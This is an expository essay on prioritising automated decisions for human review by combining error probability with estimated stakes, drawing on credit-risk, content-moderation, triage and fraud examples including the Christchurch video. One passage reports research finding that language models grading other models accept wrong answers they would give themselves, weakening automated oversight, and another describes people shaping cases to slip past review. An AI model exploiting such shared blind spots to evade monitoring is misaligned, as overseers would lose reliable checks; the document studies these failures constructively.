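Recovering money can take years, so a bank that wants recent data may have to train its model on estimated losses. Marin studied 1,218 corporate bankruptcies in the United States and had documented recoveries for only 126. For the other 89.7%, Marin estimated the loss from the last balance sheet before bankruptcy by assuming that creditors would receive the company's assets at their stated value. The estimated losses averaged about 8%. The documented cases were mostly severe liquidations, with losses close to 100%.

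All four standard methods that Marin tested did worse than always guessing the average. A random forest did worst, with an R² of −0.664. It predicted values between 0.32 and 0.38, while the actual values ranged from 0.01 to 0.95. A method that gave more weight to the most informative variables reached an R² of 0.191.

That better result is hard to interpret because the test data contained the same share of estimated losses as the training data. A model could score well by reproducing the balance-sheet formula instead of predicting what creditors received. The most informative variables were ratios of debt to assets and equity, which are closely related to the assets and liabilities in the formula, so they may have ranked highly partly for that reason. Marin's data are stronger evidence that the choice of proxy target can matter a great deal. The same kind of loss averaged about 8% when recorded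 one way and 100% when recorded another, and neither group is likely to represent a typical bankruptcy.

### Good rankings with default rates that are too low

The most promising recent models are tabular foundation models. Developers train them on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A bank can then give such a model a table of past loans with their outcomes and get predictions for new loans without training it again. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these models against older methods on 14 datasets about defaults and seven about loss given default.

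| Model | AUC for defaults | R² for loss given default | Average error in the default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.537 | 1.42 points too low |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.530 | 0.68 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.487 | 1.27 points too high |

The foundation models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 outperformed CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and was the best of the older methods. Their lead was small for defaults, clearer for losses, and larger when data were scarce. With the data on losses cut to 130 loans, TabPFN-3 had an R² of 0.449 and CatBoost 0.325. Better predictions from small datasets are useful for banks, which may know the final losses on only a few defaulted loans.

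But TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, and TabICLv2 did so in 13. Logistic regression, which wasn't among the best at ranking, was only 0.08 points too low on average. AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because subtracting the same amount from every probability leaves their order unchanged.

Multiplying those probabilities by the size of the loss can change the order. Suppose the bank would lose $100,000 if one borrower defaulted and $15,000 if another did, and the true probabilities of default are 2% and 10%. The expected losses are $2,000 and $1,500, so the larger loan should be reviewed first. If the model puts both probabilities 1.42 points too low, at 0.58% and 8.58%, the expected losses become $580 and $1,287, and the smaller loan would be reviewed first. A uniform error most distorts the expected losses of large loans that look safe, which routing by stakes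 is supposed to catch.

In practice, the errors won't be uniform, and a bank can correct much of the average error by comparing predictions with known outcomes. Banks commonly do this as a separate step, and supervisors consider calibration as well as ranking. Baesens and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the usual corrections work when there are few defaults and keep working as the economy changes.

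The models' estimates of loss given default had much less bias. TabPFN-3's were 0.35 points too low on average, although on one bank's data they were 2.92 points too low. An R² of 0.537 leaves almost half of the variation in losses unexplained, so estimates that are reasonable on average can still be far off for individual loans.

### Training on the cost of each case

The methods so far use the size of the loss only after a model has estimated the probability. Developers can also include it in training, so that errors on expensive cases count for more. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning* (2022). They used six kinds of model and nine datasets on fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit. They trained each model once with the cost of every individual case and once with the average cost of each type of error.

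Savings are the reduction in total cost compared with the cheapest policy of treating every case the same way, where 1 is perfect. With average costs, savings ranged from 0.29 to 0.35. Using individual costs instead raised savings by 0.03 to 0.07 for five of the six models and made no difference to the sixth. Accuracy by ordinary measures was slightly worse, with AUC falling by up to 0.03.

This is fair evidence that individual costs are worth using if a developer trains on costs at all. It doesn't show that training on them works better than the simpler approach of training an ordinary classifier, calibrating it, and applying a different threshold to each case, as Zadrozny and Elkan did. Vanderschueren and colleagues left cost-dependent thresholds for future research.

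A score trained on costs is also no longer a probability. In one of the methods tested, each fraud counts in proportion to its amount and each genuine payment in proportion to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a $9,000 payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent and a false alarm costs $3. An ideal model trained this way would give it a score of

(0.01 × 9,000) ÷ (0.01 × 9,000 + 0.99 × 3) = 0.97

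A $9,000 payment may score 0.97 because it is large, even though it is 99% likely to be genuine. If the bank multiplied that score by $9,000 to set the payment's priority, it would get about $8,700 instead of the correct $90, which is 1% of the payment.

Training on costs also lets a few large records strongly influence the model. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 frauds of $90 each, and a clerk mistakenly enters another $90 fraud as $90,000. That record counts as much as the other 1,000 combined. If the payment went to a florist, the model may overestimate the risk of fraud in payments to florists. In a similar test set, that record would make up half of all fraud losses, so the measured savings would depend mainly on whether the model caught it. Extreme values can also distort simple averages, and Botha and colleagues found that they distorted the estimates from run-off triangles.

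A bank could limit the effect of mistaken records by capping losses at, say, $10,000, but a real theft of $90,000 would then count as only $10,000. Training the model on the logarithm of the loss also reduces the influence of extreme values, though it tends to produce estimates that are too low. Because a few records can cause most of the error, staff can check the largest ones by hand, correct the mistakes and keep the real losses. Errors are easier to spot in loss given default than in dollar losses, because a bank rarely loses less than 0% or much more than 100% of a debt, whereas dollar losses have no such limits.

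## How a wrong stakes estimate lets serious errors pass unreviewed

Because priority is the probability of error multiplied by the harm, a confidently low estimate of the stakes keeps a case from review just as a confident classification does. Suppose a decision has a 5% chance of being wrong and would do 1,000 units of harm if it were, so its priority should be 50. The priority falls to 1 if the classifier puts the chance of error at 0.1%, or if the estimator puts the harm at 20 units. If both happen, it falls to 0.02.

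### When two models miss the same case

Suppose an automated system decides 10,000 cases. In 100 of them, a wrong decision would do 1,000 units of harm, and in the rest it would do very little. The system gets 2% of the 100 wrong, so on average it makes two serious errors, which together could do 2,000 units of harm.

A stakes estimator chooses cases for review. It catches 66 of the 100 cases it should flag. California nurses put about the same share of critically ill patients in the two most urgent triage levels. The estimator also wrongly flags 1,643 other cases. Reviewers check all 1,709 flagged cases and fix every error they see.

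If the estimator's misses are independent of the classifier's errors, the classifier is wrong on 2% of the 66 caught cases, so review averts 66 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1,320 units.

Suppose the cases the estimator misses are also harder for the classifier, which gets 5% of those 34 wrong. The missed cases then account for 1.7 of the two expected errors, which leaves 0.3 for the 66 caught cases, so review averts only 300 units.

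| | Errors are independent | Errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate on the 100 serious cases | 2% | 2% |
| Serious cases the estimator catches | 66 | 66 |
| Classifier's error rate on the 66 caught cases | 2% | about 0.45% |
| Classifier's error rate on the 34 missed cases | 2% | 5% |
| Harm averted | 1,320 | 300 |

Each model's accuracy is the same in both columns. Reviewing 1,709 cases chosen at random would avert about 342 units, so when the errors coincide, the estimator does slightly worse than random selection even though it finds two-thirds of the high-stakes cases. Review would avert nothing if all the classifier's errors were among the 34 high-stakes cases the estimator misses, and the full 2,000 units if they were all among the 66 it finds.

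The overlap can have this effect even when the correlation between the two models' errors looks small. In the second column it is about 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The classifier errs so rarely that the correlation couldn't exceed 0.20 even if all its errors fell among the missed cases. Staff are also unlikely to notice the problem, because the difference is about one extra error per 10,000 decisions, in cases that nobody reviews.

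### Why the errors coincide

One reason is that both models use the same information. Suppose the patient with a possible heart attack complains of indigestion, and the nurse records nothing else. The models that suggest a diagnosis and rate urgency both rely on that record, so one missing detail can produce a wrong diagnosis and a low urgency rating.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how shared inputs affect predictions of California house prices. They trained eight models, leaving a different input out of each, and found that the errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strong among four models that kept both location and median income, the inputs that best predicted the price.

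Shared training data has a similar effect. When the researchers trained different kinds of model on the same housing data, errors were positively correlated between every pair and strongly correlated among three of the methods. If a platform's records contain few posts in Amharic, for example, its violation classifier and its severity model will both have learned little about such posts.

Some cases are also difficult for anyone. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write, without discussing it, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. In 1984, the researchers ran each version on the same million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as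 many as expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

The students had made some of the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others allowed for only one of the two ways a test of angles can show that three points lie on a line. All the common faults in Knight and Leveson's first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom can't explain them.

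Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakened automated checking, because a model grading another model accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

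Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so high agreement isn't enough to show a shared weakness. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) subtracted this chance agreement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and still found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

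Some of the overlap may come from the test format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Only a marginal pattern remained after Ali removed the effect of guessing.

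Forecasting is closer to what a stakes estimator does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But some of that correlation comes from luck in how the events turned out. When an unlikely event happens, every good forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and two perfect forecasters would have identical errors.

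Nearly all of this evidence concerns models or programs that do the same job. A classifier and a stakes estimator predict different things, so their errors may overlap less, but none of these studies measured the difference. The overlap probably depends on the type of estimate. A severity model reads the same text as the violation classifier, so both could miss a threat in coded language. A reach forecast relies mostly on early views and the page's record, so misreading the text would hardly affect it. The 5% error rate in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and a company would have to measure it for its own models.

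### Why forecasts of large harms are too low

A stakes estimator tends to underrate the most serious cases, even if its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Most models learn to predict the average outcome for cases that look alike, and a case with an extreme outcome usually looks like many cases with ordinary outcomes.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) shows that ordinary regression predicts too little for outcomes above the mean and too much for outcomes below it, unless the inputs determine the outcome completely. As a rough guide,

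average prediction for cases with outcome y = mean + R² × (y − mean)

Suppose bad loans lose 50% of the debt on average and R² is 0.54, about what the best model of loan losses achieved. Loans that lose 90% will get an average prediction of about 72%. The gap is far wider for heavy-tailed quantities such as views, where a few cases account for much of the total. If posts average 1,000 views and R² is 0.42, the forecast from the formula for a post that reaches two million views will be about 1.2 million too low.

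A calibrated estimator can still let serious errors pass unreviewed. The estimator in the earlier example was calibrated when it forecast 500 views for each of 100 posts, but it missed the one that reached 45,050.

Noisy inputs push a model's predictions further toward the average. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that random error in an input weakens the relationship the model learns. In a simple regression, if the error is as large as the real variation between cases, the model learns only half of the true effect. Collecting more examples of extreme cases doesn't solve this. Reach forecasts are likely to have this problem, because a post's view count after five minutes is a noisy measure of how contagious the post is.

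Statisticians can stretch compressed predictions back out. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes ways to do this for satellite-based estimates of poverty, where the aim is to compare group averages. Reviewers, however, need to find individual cases, and stretching every forecast by the same factor leaves the cases in the same order. If 100 posts each have a forecast of 500 views, their forecasts will still be identical after stretching, so reviewers still can't tell which post is the exception.

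### Converting back from logarithms

Training on logarithms limits the influence of a few huge cases, but converting the prediction back gives the median, the value that half of similar cases will exceed. Expected harm depends on the mean, which is higher because it includes the rare huge cases. If the errors in the logarithm follow a bell curve with standard deviation s,

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

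When s is 2, the mean is e², or about 7.4, times the median, so a median forecast of 500 views corresponds to an average of about 3,700.

Using the median loss instead of the mean can change which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose an approved payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, the model predicts a median loss of $100, and a review costs $3. If the bank uses the median, it calculates an expected loss of $1 and skips the review. If it uses the mean of $739, the expected loss is $7.39, which is more than the review costs.

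Ranking by the median instead of the mean can change the order of the queue when s differs between cases, and it does differ because some cases are harder to predict than others. Suppose a post from an established page has a median forecast of 2,000 views and an s of 0.5, and a post from a new account has a median of 500 and an s of 2. Their means are about 2,270 and 3,700. Ranking by the median puts the established page's post first, although the new account's post has the larger expected audience.

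*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) found this problem in Amazon's forecasts of device sales. All five kinds of model examined, including neural networks and random forests, predicted too few sales. Multiplying every forecast by a single correction factor removed at most half of the bias, because larger forecasts needed larger corrections. For one group of products, a model's smaller forecasts had to be multiplied by 1.1 to 1.5, and its largest by about 2.5. Training directly on sales instead of their logarithm made the forecasts worse, because sales on days such as Black Friday are so far from normal.

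Models of insurance claims have the same bias. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) used a single factor for each test dataset and called it "quite blunt", but found it crucial for getting total costs right.

### Overestimates at the top of the queue

By contrast, the cases at the top of a queue tend to have stakes estimates that are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

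The effect remains when some options really are better. After correcting an error in their original simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that the disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, when true values were one standard deviation apart. With that spacing, the highest estimate belonged to the best option 73% of the time.

Reviewers start with the cases that have the highest estimated stakes, but many of those estimates are high partly because of an upward error. Reviewers therefore waste time on cases that are less serious than estimated. If some estimates are noisier than others, the cases with noisy estimates will crowd the top of the queue. When the number of reviewers is limited, those cases take the place of more serious ones.

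Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in simple cases means moving them toward the mean. Suppose the true stakes of cases vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator adds random errors with the same standard deviation. Cases it puts 2 units above the mean will, on average, be only 1 unit above it. Halving every estimate's distance from the mean corrects this, but a case whose true stakes are 2 units above the mean will then get an estimate only 1 unit above it, on average.

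The correction that keeps the top estimates from being too high therefore understates the stakes in the most serious cases. The adjusted estimates are still the right ones for ranking cases by expected harm, because the estimator can't separate accurate high estimates from inflated ones.

### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast about 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Facebook's classifier failed to recognize the video, and the company's rule for ordering user reports didn't prioritize the first report.

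In Facebook's own account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019) says the video of the Christchurch attack didn't trigger automatic detection because such systems need thousands of examples to learn from and attacks like this are rare. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal document that says the broadcast scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence. Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019) reports that a Facebook executive told British lawmakers the gunman's head-mounted camera had made the video harder to recognize.

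Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported the video. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook gave faster review to reports about live videos, because emergency services might still be able to help. Videos that had recently been live got the same faster review only if the user reported them for suicide. This user had chosen another category, so the report went through what Rosen calls "different procedures".

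A rule that people had written caused the routing failure. It used two simple measures of urgency, whether a video was live and which category the user chose, and these worked for the emergency Facebook had in mind. Rosen doesn't mention any forecast of the video's audience, so the case isn't evidence that a reach model failed.

An accurate forecast of the video's own views might not have helped either, because most of the later harm came from copies. The original had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, within minutes of a call from the New Zealand police. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people posted them. An estimator would have had to predict the copying to rate the stakes high enough.

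It isn't clear how much a faster review would have achieved. Before Facebook learned of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site. Rosen also doesn't say how long the first report waited.

Facebook concluded it should reconsider its reporting rules and expand the categories that lead to accelerated review. According to Gizmodo, by June 2019 it had also decided to let users report violence or terrorism in one click and to add an internal "Terrorism" tag. To supply the missing examples, it collected police footage, military videos and recordings of recreational shooting. According to the internal document, this cut the time to detect a live shooting from five minutes to about 12 seconds. Facebook's systems still missed some later broadcasts of killings.

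Rosen also warned against flagging too much. If software flagged thousands of live-streamed video games that resemble shootings, reviewers could miss a real one.

### People who make cases look small

Some users edited the Christchurch video and uploaded it again to get it past Facebook's software. Others unintentionally made copies harder to match, for instance by filming a television screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

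Someone who wants to avoid review can try to make a case look unimportant as well as innocent. They may split something large into parts that each seem minor, or leave out details that would raise the estimate. The two models' errors then coincide because someone is trying to cause both. In the worked example, a person who could reliably get harmful cases into the 34 that the estimator misses would only have to fool the classifier.

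Past data may not reveal this danger. An estimator trained on records made before people knew how the queue worked could be much more accurate on those records than on cases from people who are trying to avoid the queue.

### Reporting the uncertainty of an estimate

An obvious remedy is to give a range with each forecast, so that reviewers can check cases where the harm might be large. This helps when the uncertainty is visible in the data. Past forecasts for new accounts will often have been far off, so the software can give the next new account a wide range. If the forecast for the flagged post has a median of 500 views, and the natural logarithm of views is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the chance that the post will reach two million views is about 1 in 60,000. That chance is small, but the wide range still gives the platform a reason to look at the post.

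However, the range is also an estimate, made from the same inputs and past cases as the forecast. Suppose the software misclassifies the post as a more predictable kind and reports a standard deviation of 1. The mean forecast drops from about 3,700 views to about 820, and the chance of two million views to less than one in a quadrillion. A rule that sends uncertain cases to reviewers will not select the post, because its forecast now looks low and certain.

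Planning for the worst case has a similar limit. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (Wang and Tang, 2012) describes a way to choose a classifier when the harm from each type of mistake is uncertain. Developers list several possible sets of harm values, and the method picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case total harm. Wang and Tang show that the method can ignore any set if another has values at least as high for both types of mistake. If only the harm from a missed violation is uncertain, the method therefore plans for the largest value listed.

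A platform that lists 500, 5,000 and 50,000 as a post's possible audience sizes will plan for 50,000, which is far too low if the post reaches two million people. Adding two million to the list would cover that post, but the platform would then have to treat every post as if it might reach that many people, and it doesn't have enough reviewers to do that.

Another model could estimate how reliable the ranges are, but it would be trained on the same records, which often lack the true outcomes of unreviewed cases. It could make the same mistake about any case that looks like thousands of harmless ones. A person will see such a case only if something other than the estimate, such as a random check, sends it to review.

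## Routing rules that allow for error in the stakes estimate

A good routing rule takes into account that a platform can reconsider a post it didn't send to review. If the platform passes over the flagged post at 40 views, it can look again at 400, when it knows more about how the post is spreading.

### Waiting until the stakes are clearer

Platforms commonly rank posts either by the harm they are doing now or the harm they are likely to do in the future. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, first posted May 2025, revised August 2026) shows that both rankings fail when stakes are uncertain and changing. In the paper's example, one text post and one video arrive each period, and a single reviewer can check one post per period. A post does no more harm once the reviewer checks it.

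| Post | Harm in the first period | Harm in each of the next four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Half of the videos | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The other half | 3 | 6 | 27 |

Nobody can tell the two kinds of video apart until their second period. A new video is doing more harm than a new text post (3 units against 2), and its expected total harm is also higher (15 against 10). Both rankings therefore send every new video to the reviewer, who never gets to a text post. The unchecked text posts do an average of 10 units of harm per period.

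Now suppose the platform lets each video wait for one period. Half the videos turn out to need no review. The reviewer checks the others before they cause any of their remaining 24 units of harm, and spends the free periods on new text posts. Each video causes 3 units of harm and half the text posts cause 10, so average harm falls to 8 units per period.

Waiting works here because a video does little harm in its first period. If it did 6 units instead of 3, waiting would lead to 11 units per period, and it would be better to review every video immediately. Waiting also depends on the reviewer coming back to the videos. If the reviewer never did, the average would be 15 units.

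Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a general rule that caps future harm at the amount a reviewer could prevent by checking another case instead. A case's priority is the harm it will do this period plus its expected future harm, with the cap applied to each possible future before averaging. The cap is justified because the platform can always review the case later, once it sees that the case is serious, and would then give up only that amount of prevention elsewhere.

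In the example, the cap is 10. A new text post has a priority of 2 + 8 = 10. A new video has an even chance of doing 24 more units of harm, which the cap reduces to 10, so its priority is 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. If the video proves harmful, its priority rises to 6 + 10 = 16. The reviewer therefore checks known harmful videos first, then new text posts, then new videos.

For real posts, the researchers use a simpler version:

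priority = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped)

Developers can replace every view count above the cap with the cap itself before training the forecasting model on past posts. This keeps a few posts with very high view counts from dominating the training.

The researchers simulated the rule on the daily view histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, with randomly generated violation scores and a cap of about 9.9 million views. Reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the videos. The capped rule led to at least 3.6% fewer violating views than ranking by recent views or by predicted remaining views, each weighted by the probability of violation. It could match those rankings with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. A version given each video's actual future views did much better than the capped rule, so better forecasts would also be valuable.

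In these data, the platform looked again once a day. That would be too slow for Facebook posts like those described earlier, which typically got half their engagement within three hours.

### What the robustness tests covered

Gocmen and colleagues also varied the view patterns and the violation scores. On artificial data that imitated ordinary users' posts, the rule reduced violating views by 0.6% to 6%. It helped less with artificial ads, whose views are steadier, and had no consistent advantage for ads when reviewers could check 2% of posts or fewer. The advantage largely remained when the violation scores contained random errors of up to 27 percentage points, except for ads.

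One test is relevant to confident errors because the software started with scores between 0.1% and 1%, although the true chance of a violation could be anything from 0% to 100%. In each period, a violating post had a 10% chance of drawing a user report and a harmless one had a 1% chance. The software used these rates to update its scores, so a post that starts at 0.5% rises to about 5% after one report and 33% after two.

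The capped rule did worse in this test because it multiplied future views by a score that was still too low. A version that predicted violating views directly, and so allowed for later changes in the score, still worked well. But training it requires complete view histories of posts that break the rules, and a platform has few of those because it removes such posts.

None of the tests included reviewer mistakes. The average numbers of reviewers and new posts stayed the same throughout each simulation, and the view forecasts never went out of date. The researchers do prove that the extra harm from errors in the priority scores grows at most in proportion to the largest error. That guarantee is weak for the flagged post, because one confident mistake can make the largest error very large.

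The rule gives some protection against a bad forecast because it also uses recent views, which are measured. If the flagged post gets 50,000 views in an hour, its priority will be at least 0.01 × 50,000, or 500, even if the model predicts a small audience.

### Planning for a larger harm than expected

When harm could occur before a case gets a second look, a platform can route the case based on a high quantile of the forecast stakes, such as the 95th percentile, which only one in 20 similar cases will exceed.

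Suppose a post has a 5% chance of breaking the rules, and the platform reviews any post with more than 100 expected violating views. One in ten posts like this one reaches 40,000 views, and the others get 500.

| Forecast used | Views | Multiplied by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 500 | 25 |
| Average | 4,450 | 222.5 |
| 95th percentile | 40,000 | 2,000 |

A platform that uses the median will skip the post. Using the average would get this one reviewed, but the average isn't always enough. The flagged post has a median forecast of 500 views and a standard deviation of 2 in the logarithm, so its average is about 3,700 views and its 95th percentile about 13,400. Multiplying each by a 1% chance of a violation gives 37 for the average and 134 for the 95th percentile, and only the second is high enough to send the post to a reviewer.

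Developers train a model to predict the 95th percentile of views by penalizing it 19 times as much per view for predicting too low as for predicting too high. About 5% of similar cases then exceed the model's prediction.

However, a quantile is unaffected by how large the outcomes above it are. For the earlier group of 100 posts that averaged 500 views, the 95th percentile is 50, so routing on it would make the one post that reached 45,050 views even harder to find.

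The quantile rule also favors cases merely because their stakes are hard to predict. Suppose a second post also has a 5% chance of breaking the rules and is certain to get 10,000 views. Reviewing it would prevent 500 violating views on average, compared with 222.5 for the uncertain post. The quantile rule still puts the uncertain post first, because it gives that post a score of 2,000 and the second post a score of 500.

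If harm is proportional to views and the average is accurate, ranking by the average prevents more harm than ranking by the quantile. The quantile makes sense when the average is probably too low, as it often is for heavy-tailed quantities, or when one very large harm is worse than many small ones with the same total.

A fixed threshold can also send more cases to review than people can handle. Lykouris and Weng propose a threshold that rises as the queue grows. Their rule multiplies the loss that review could prevent over a post's lifetime by a weight, and adds the post to the queue if the result is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting.

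The rule also catches serious cases that a threshold on average harm would miss. Suppose 2% of one type of post do 100 units of harm an hour and the rest do 10 units of good. The average post does 7.8 units of good, so a threshold on average harm would leave them all up without review. But leaving them up has an expected loss of 2 units an hour per post. Posts of another type are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good an hour. They look borderline, but leaving them up has an expected loss of only half a unit an hour per post.

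### Whether a second look can still prevent the harm

When a post has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 40,000 views, the quantile rule sets the post's priority as if it will reach 40,000, while the capped rule limits how much that chance can add to the priority. Which rule is better depends on how much of the harm happens before anyone can look at the post again.

Suppose that reviewing this post now means giving up the chance to prevent 100 violating views elsewhere. Never reviewing it results in 222.5 violating views on average.

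The platform could also wait and review the post only if it takes off. If it can tell this before the post has gained many views, the expected cost of the later review is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the post stays small, the platform leaves it alone, which adds 0.9 × 25, or 22.5. The total is 32.5. But if a share f of the 40,000 views arrives before the second look, then

cost of waiting = 32.5 + 200 × f

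Waiting is better than reviewing immediately as long as f, the share of the post's total views that come before the second look, is below about a third. If 15,000 of the post's 40,000 views come before the second look, f is 0.375, and it would have been better to review the post at the start.

The same comparison applies to payments and patients. An instant transfer does all its harm at once, so the bank should plan for a large loss before it releases the money. A possible heart attack also calls for caution at the start, because heart muscle that dies while the patient waits won't recover. A patient with a mild fever and steady vital signs can usually wait for a second set of readings. For posts, the answer depends on the violation, since spam does its harm gradually and a threat may do most of it at once.

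### Holding a case until someone can look

A temporary hold reduces how much of the harm happens before the second look. A platform can slow a post's spread without removing it, for instance by showing it to the author's followers but not recommending it to anyone else. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has warned that recommender systems can worsen the spread of illegal content. According to the law firm Bates Wells, Ofcom's 2025 proposals include keeping such content out of suggested feeds.

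A stricter version stops a post from spreading once it reaches a set number of engagements, until a moderator approves it. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) simulated this "virality circuit breaker" for anti-vaccine posts. A limit of 100 engagements led to a lasting fall in engagement with them, but limits of 500 and 1,000 did not. The paper concluded that the lowest limit might not be practical, because moderators would have to check every post that reached it.

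The simulation drew each post's engagements from a Poisson distribution, in which results far above the average are very rare. Real engagement varies much more, so the simulation may have understated how much the higher limits could help with the few posts that get far more engagement than expected.

A hold also has to start early enough, because a late one delays people without preventing much harm. In simulations of message forwarding, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) found that a message that kept circulating for at least 150 steps usually reached nearly everyone. At around 50 steps, many people had seen the message without passing it on, and disabling forwarding could still prevent most of the spread.

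An engagement limit depends on a count instead of a forecast, so it works even if the forecast is far too low. But it also catches harmless popular posts. If 2% of the posts that reach the limit break the rules, the platform delays 49 harmless posts for each violating one. A few hours' delay may not matter for a recipe, but it could make a flood warning useless.

Banks face a similar trade-off when they delay payments. Suppose a $9,000 transfer has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and a one-day hold would let the bank stop the fraud. The hold saves $90 on average, but 99 times out of 100 it delays a genuine customer. The hold is worthwhile if the delay costs that customer less than about $91. Someone moving money into savings may hardly notice, while someone paying the deposit on a home could lose the purchase. For a $90 payment with the same chance of fraud, the delay would have to cost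 less than about 91 cents.

Patients' illnesses can progress while they wait, but nurses can repeat triage during that time. If 20 people are waiting and each check takes three minutes, a round takes an hour of a nurse's time, so a round every half hour would keep two nurses fully occupied. A department with fewer nurses could concentrate on patients whose condition might worsen quickly, such as those with asthma or chest pain.

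A hold also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. Without them, a hold can last too long, as Meta's cross-check reviews did, which left many violating posts up for days.

### Floors that no estimate can override

All of these rules except the engagement limit still rely on an estimate or on somebody's judgment. A floor sets a minimum priority based on a simple fact about the case. For example, triage software could assign level 1 or 2 to every patient whose oxygen saturation is below 92%, whatever its model predicts. Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index are only asked to reconsider the level.

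The floor has to apply to the final priority. Suppose a platform sets the stakes of every possible death threat to at least 50,000 units. If the classifier is wrongly 99.99% sure that a post is harmless, the post's priority is only 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5, and no reviewer sees it. Meta's constant for severe posts with few viewers has the same weakness if the severity model fails to recognize the violation. Sending every post that users report as a death threat straight to a reviewer would avoid both problems.

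Once a case triggers a minimum level of review, other information shouldn't be able to remove it. ChatGPT Health's suicide crisis banner disappeared when researchers added normal lab results. A separate check of the patient's own words would have kept it in place.

Floors suit harms that are severe, easy to recognize and fairly rare. Floors that cover too many cases use up reviewers' time. Meta once reserved a fixed amount of reviewer capacity for each type of violation, but Avadhanula and colleagues report that this arrangement couldn't keep up as violations changed. A single ranking across all types later raised total integrity value significantly.

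A rigid limit also causes false alarms. With the limit set at 100, the 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 would go to level 2, although her other signs are normal. Raising the limit to 130 would avoid this but miss some seriously ill patients. Floors also cover only the dangers their designers thought of, as Facebook found when its fast review for recently live videos covered suicide reports but not a terrorist attack.

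### Missing and unfamiliar information

Developers often fill in a missing value with the average from other cases. The model then treats a patient whose oxygen level nobody has measured the same as one with normal oxygen. A safer method is to run the estimate again with a bad but plausible value. If the patient stays at level 3 even with a low oxygen reading, the missing value doesn't matter. If the patient moves to level 2, a nurse should measure the oxygen level, which takes less than a minute, or treat the patient as level 2 until someone can.

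Treating cases with missing information as high-stakes also makes it harder to avoid review by leaving out details. The drawbacks depend on how common the gaps are and what happens to the people affected. If 10% of posts come from new accounts and reviewers can check only 1% of all posts, the platform can't treat every new account as high-stakes. Holding these posts would also mostly affect newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. Patients without medical records, by contrast, would get extra attention.

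A model may have all the information about a case but have seen few similar ones. Avadhanula and colleagues describe how Meta's queue allows for this by adding a margin to each severity estimate. The margin is larger when reviewers have checked fewer similar posts. If a new type of post has an estimated severity of 10 and a margin of 30, the software ranks it as if its severity were 40. Other things being equal, four times as much review data halves the margin to 15. The software also gives old reviews less weight, so the margin can grow again if reviewers stop seeing that type of post.

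The margin makes the system more likely to send posts flagged by a new rule to reviewers, whose decisions show how reliable the rule is. This helped Meta respond to a wave of racist emojis aimed at Black football players after a European Championship final. Staff quickly wrote a rule that flagged posts combining those emojis with discussion of football.

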